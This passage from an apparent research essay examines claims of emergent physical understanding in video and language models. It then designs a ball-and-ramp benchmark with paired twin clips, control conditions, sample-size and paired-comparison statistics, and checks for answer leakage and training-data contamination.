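Garrido and colleagues call an ability emergent if the model wasn't trained for it, and V-JEPA never received labels for possible and impossible events. Han and colleagues use the term the same way, because nobody built separate parts into their language models. Evidence for this kind of emergence would be a physical expectation that holds in new scenes, that the model's training did not single out, and that an untrained network lacks. V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys fits this well, but its near-chance score on IntPhys 2 suggests that the expectation holds only in some new scenes. An ability that appears only after training on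 labelled or purpose-made examples isn't emergent. Kim and colleagues trained their models on tens of thousands of clips in which objects vanish or jump, so noticing a vanished ball wouldn't count as emergent for those models. The line is harder to draw for models trained on text, because text includes direct statements of physical facts, such as that iron sinks.

Li, Xu and colleagues write that an understanding of some visual concepts emerges as language models grow. Their scores for four sizes of OPT, on a test where random guessing would get 50%, show how abruptly this happens.

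| Parameters | Usual colour of an object | Which object is larger | Which object is heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 70.0% | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 76.9% | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| 13 billion | 79.6% | 57.6% | 50.1% |
| 175 billion | 83.1% | 59.2% | 50.2% |

Colour and size improve gradually, and weight doesn't improve at all. None of the three jumps.

Strict scoring can make a gradual improvement look like a jump. If a model has to get all 16 of a set of independent answers right, as in the strict measure that Kelly and colleagues used, its strict score goes from 3% to 19%, 44% and 85% as its accuracy on single answers rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%. Evidence for an abrupt change would therefore have to come from scores on single answers, in a series of models that differ only in size. Scores that stayed at chance over several sizes and then rose sharply would support an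 abrupt change, while a smooth rise would count against it.

The video results don't settle the matter, because the flat scores on IntPhys 2 are consistent both with a jump at some size beyond V-JEPA 2's and with no jump at all. Scores like these could distinguish the two only if those who expect a jump said in advance at what size it should come.

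## How would a test that separates understanding from guessing be built?

Before running a whole test, researchers can also work out what scores they should expect from a model that guesses and from one that uses physics to predict the outcome. They can then change the test until those expected scores differ. A simple example with a ball, a ramp and a gap shows how.

### The scene and its twins

A ball rolls along a level track, goes down a ramp 9 cm high and leaves the ramp's flat lower end. It then flies over a 30 cm gap towards a platform 19.6 cm below the end of the ramp. The clip stops while the ball is still on the track, and the question is whether the ball will land on the platform or in the gap.

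If a solid ball rolls without slipping and its speed on the track is u metres per second, its speed v at the end of the ramp satisfies

v² = u² + (10/7) × 9.8 × 0.09 = u² + 1.26

The ball falls 19.6 cm in √(2 × 0.196/9.8) = 0.2 seconds, so it travels 0.2 × v metres sideways. To cross 30 cm it needs v = 1.5 m/s, which requires a track speed u of about 1.0 m/s. The twins therefore have track speeds of 0.8 and 1.2 m/s. The slower ball travels 27.6 cm and misses the platform, and the faster one travels 32.9 cm and lands on it.

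Software can produce hundreds of such pairs with different heights, gaps, colours and camera angles. Sreekumar and Boddeti made their collision videos with PyBullet, which computes the motion, and Blender, which draws it. The same tools would work here, as would the DominoBench rule of dropping any pair whose outcome would change if the friction were slightly different.

The twins share a track layout, but the ball's position could still reveal the answer. In a two-second clip, the faster ball travels 2.4 metres and the slower one 1.6, so if every clip started at the same spot, the last frame alone would show which ball was faster. The software should start each clip at a random point on a long track, and a trial with single frames can show whether this worked.

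### Eight runs

Each model answers in eight conditions, always with pairs of items that have opposite answers.

| Run | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Main | The clip, the question and the two answer options |
| Text-only | The question and options, with an unrelated clip |
| Options-only | The two options |
| Reversed | A clip of a very fast ball, or the same clip played backwards |
| Shuffled | The reversed pairs with their frames in random order |
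| Exact text | The speed, heights and gap in words, with no clip |
| Altered gravity | Clips of a dropped ball, then the slower twin's clip |
| New action | The clip and a sentence about a change to the scene |

The text-only condition uses an unrelated clip, as Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*. They argue that a blank image is an unnatural input that makes models behave unpredictably, while a mismatched one is still a normal picture. They also swapped the questions, and one model shown two creatures answered "symbiotic" when asked where a giraffe was. Only four of the 23 picture benchmarks they tested required both the picture and the question. A model could also ignore the question in the ball test if every item asked the same thing, so half the pairs should ask whether the ball falls into the gap.

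In the reversed clip, the fast ball rolls away from the ramp and never reaches the platform. Shuffling the frames makes the two clips indistinguishable. Shuffling the main pairs would be less useful, because a model could sort the frames by the ball's position.

The text-only, options-only and shuffled runs check whether the test leaks answers. In each run, the model gets the same information for both members of a pair. If it answers "platform" with probability p, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%. A clearly higher score would mean that something, such as a file name, is giving away the answer.

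**Altered gravity.** The model first watches a ball drop one metre, which takes 0.45 seconds under normal gravity and 0.64 under half gravity. It then watches the slower twin's clip, which is the same file in both cases because gravity doesn't change a ball's speed on a level track. The ball misses the platform under normal gravity but travels 31.9 cm and lands on it under half gravity.

The ball can't start from rest at the top of the ramp, because under weaker gravity it would leave the ramp more slowly but stay in the air longer by the same factor, and so travel 22 cm whatever the gravity. The drop clips need many frames with the time written on each, because half gravity looks like normal gravity played at 71% speed. The clips should also come without worked answers, because the models in the InPhyRe study copied such answers.

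Some models may not detect the change in gravity. *PhysEditWorld* reports that Qwen3-VL 8B sorted only 24.7% of game clips correctly into low, normal and high gravity, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. A separate question about the strength of gravity would show whether a model failed to detect the change or failed to use it.

To test whether a model can predict the effect of a new action, two different videos should be paired with the same sentence, such as "the platform moves 5 cm further away". In this example, the balls in the two videos have speeds of 1.2 and 1.5, and both would cross the original gap. After the platform moves, only the faster ball gets across, so a model that ignores either the sentence or the video gets at least one of the two wrong. If the test instead used one video and said that the platform moves either 5 cm closer or 5 cm further away, a model could get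 both right without the video, since closer suggests success and further suggests failure.

### Five imaginary models

The scores below assume five simple kinds of model:

- The text guesser always gives the answer that the wording makes most likely.
- The single-frame reader judges from the layout in one frame.
- The scene matcher has trained on thousands of ordinary ramp clips and gives the outcome of the most similar one.
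- The predictor with poor eyesight does the physics correctly, but its estimate of how far the ball travels is typically off by 4 cm.
- The predictor with good eyesight is typically off by 1 cm.

The first three predictors can't do the calculation, even when given the numbers in words. The predictor with poor eyesight gets the slower main twin right 73% of the time and the faster one 76%, so it gets both right about 56% of the time.

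| Pair accuracy | Main | Reversed | Exact text | Altered gravity | New action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text guesser | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Single-frame reader | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scene matcher | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Predictor, poor eyesight | 56% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| Predictor, good eyesight | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 98% |

The next table lists the runs that separate each two models.

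| | Single-frame reader | Scene matcher | Predictor, poor eyesight | Predictor, good eyesight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text guesser | None | Main, reversed | All five | All five |
| Single-frame reader | | Main, reversed | All five | All five |
| Scene matcher | | | All but reversed | Exact text, gravity, action |
| Predictor, poor eyesight | | | | Main, gravity, action |

The test still cannot distinguish a model that guesses from the text from one that reads a single frame, because the pairs cancel out any advantage from layout as well as wording. This matters little, since neither model understands the scene. Researchers could tell the two apart by widening the gap and checking which model's answers change.

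Most real models can do school physics in words, so one that guesses from text might still score 100% on the exact-text run. That run shows whether a model can do the calculation, and the main run shows whether it does so from a video.

A more serious problem is that researchers could mistake a model that matches scenes to its training data for a good predictor, if that data included low gravity and moving platforms. After training on clips with varied gravity, the Qwen model in *PhysEditWorld* classified 95.3% of new clips correctly. No finite test can rule out that a model passed by memorising enough cases, but researchers can make that explanation less likely by choosing gravities and actions outside the range of earlier versions of the test.

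### How many pairs

Suppose a model gets 30% of the main pairs right, where coin tosses would get 25%. The handbook page *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives the number of pairs n needed to tell these apart:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is 0.25 and p₁ is 0.30. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called the test's power. The formula gives about 610 pairs, or 630 with a small correction that NIST also describes. Telling 40% from 25% takes about 71 pairs.

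A model that usually gives both twins the same answer can have lower pair accuracy than coin tossing and still show evidence that it can tell them apart. Suppose it gives both twins the same answer in 480 of 600 pairs, gets both right in 75 and gets both wrong in 45. Its pair accuracy is 12.5%, compared with 25% for coin tosses, but a model that couldn't tell the twins apart would produce a split as uneven as 75 to 45 only about 6 times in 1,000.

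The usual correction for chance, (12.5 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), gives −17% and hides that ability. Subtracting the share of pairs with both answers wrong from the share with both right gives 5%. With balanced pairs, this difference equals DominoBench's skill measure, 2a − 1, where a is accuracy. It also equals Youden's J, the share of successful crossings the model calls successful minus the share of failures it calls successful. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests whether models decline questions that can't be answered from a video, uses J so that a model that declines everything gets no credit.

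### Comparing two models

Two models that answer the same pairs will get many of the same ones wrong, and a good comparison accounts for this overlap. Suppose model A gets 270 of 600 pairs right (45%) and model B gets 240 (40%). If the two sets of answers were separate samples, equally good models would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time.

Now suppose that A alone was right on 70 pairs and B alone on 40. The other 490 pairs don't distinguish the models. McNemar's test looks only at the 110 that do:

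z = (70 − 40) ÷ √(70 + 40) ≈ 2.9

A gap that large would arise by luck about 0.4% of the time. The paired comparison detects a difference that is uncertain from the totals alone, and it needs no extra data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for this reason, and calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes roughly 970 questions under typical conditions.

Miller also warns against treating related questions as independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once the calculation accounted for this grouping. In the ball test, 1,220 answers to 610 pairs count as 610 observations, and fewer if many pairs reuse the same layout.

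Comparing many models also raises the risk of false alarms. Nine models form 36 pairs, and testing each pair at a 5% false-alarm rate produces about two false alarms on average. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined a published ranking of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for the number of comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Only total scores were public, which ruled out a paired analysis that might have found some of those three gaps significant.

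### Keeping the test out of the training data

Keeping the answers private is the simplest way to keep them out of training data, and *IntPhys 2* does this for its held-out set. It helps less if the videos have circulated, and copies are hard to find. *Real2SimLab* (2026) notes that reworded questions can pass the usual checks for overlapping text, and that the same recording can appear in several datasets after being resized or clipped.

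A generator avoids this, because a new random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) produces new scenes, and the simulator supplies the answers. Ferrara released DominoBench's generator for this purpose. Some of the robot videos in *RoboGaze* (2026) were generated after every tested model had been released, so no model could have trained on them.

New scenes can still follow old patterns. If the generator puts most gaps near 30 cm, a model trained on last year's version of the test can learn to guess 30 cm.

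### Training on the test set

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to find such patterns before releasing a benchmark:

1. Split the benchmark's questions into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model on four parts, with the answers but without the images or videos.
3. Test it on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until each part has been the test once, so that the model never answers a question it trained on.

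The model's gain in score from this training measures how much the benchmark's text reveals about the answers. The model was Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (distances and layouts of rooms, on video) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position in pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar (selected to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
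| Video-MME (general video) | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, and a model can easily learn their patterns and guess many answers without visual input. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting answers are "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them.

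The MMMU result shows why a plain text-only test is still necessary. Training added nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably by using general knowledge, which this method isn't designed to measure.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether new scenes solve the problem. They generated 10,000 training questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms, and trained a video model on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. Nearly all of the improvement could therefore have come from patterns in the text, even though the test rooms were new.

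They then wrote filters that removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, targeting the most predictable ones. The trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. This widened the gap from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. The filters changed the gap much less for most other models. The questions flagged also depend on the version of the method used. Two versions flagged 1,132 questions between them and agreed on only 68.

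In the ball test, each question appears with both answers, so a text-only model can't learn anything from the main pairs. Both versions of a question must be in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise, a model could memorise the answer to one version, repeat it for the other and score below 50%, which would hide text cues that give away answers elsewhere in the test. Text-only training can't find cues in the pictures, so researchers should also train a small model on single frames.

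### What the design costs

Eight runs of 610 pairs require 9,760 answers from each model, before any repeats. Making the scenes takes less computing. Ferrara's generator produced DominoBench in about 11 hours on one machine.

The larger drawback of simulated scenes is their lack of realism. V-JEPA scored 98% on the old IntPhys scenes but near chance on the more realistic ones, so results from simple graphics may not hold elsewhere. *CRONOS* (2026), a test of video generators, is somewhat reassuring. It compared simulated collisions, falls and hidden objects with filmed real versions, and found a similar ranking of models and similar mistakes. But the experiment was small, and generators may respond to realism differently from models that answer questions. For the ball test, filming about 70 real pairs would be enough to tell a score of 40% from chance, and a model that did well only on the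 simulated pairs would need further checking.

Filtering out the questions that one model can answer would bias the test, as the Qwen filter did in *Video-Index*. The ball test can instead set its difficulty by changing the physics. With speeds of 0.3 and 1.7, the twins travel 23 and 41 cm, and the predictor with poor eyesight would get 95% of pairs right instead of 56%, while the text guesser would stay at 0%. Plotting scores against the size of the difference between twins shows how precise a model's estimates are.

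Human scores are only useful if people take the same test as the models. Each person should answer both twins of a pair, mixed in among other clips, with one try at each and no majority vote. They should also watch the same gravity clips. One group could watch the full video while another sees only the frames the model receives, which would show how much frame sampling lowers scores. People should do the text-only run too. In the *Video-Index* study, volunteers scored 55.0% with the video and 17.5% without it, so Song and colleagues could compare how much the video helped people and models.
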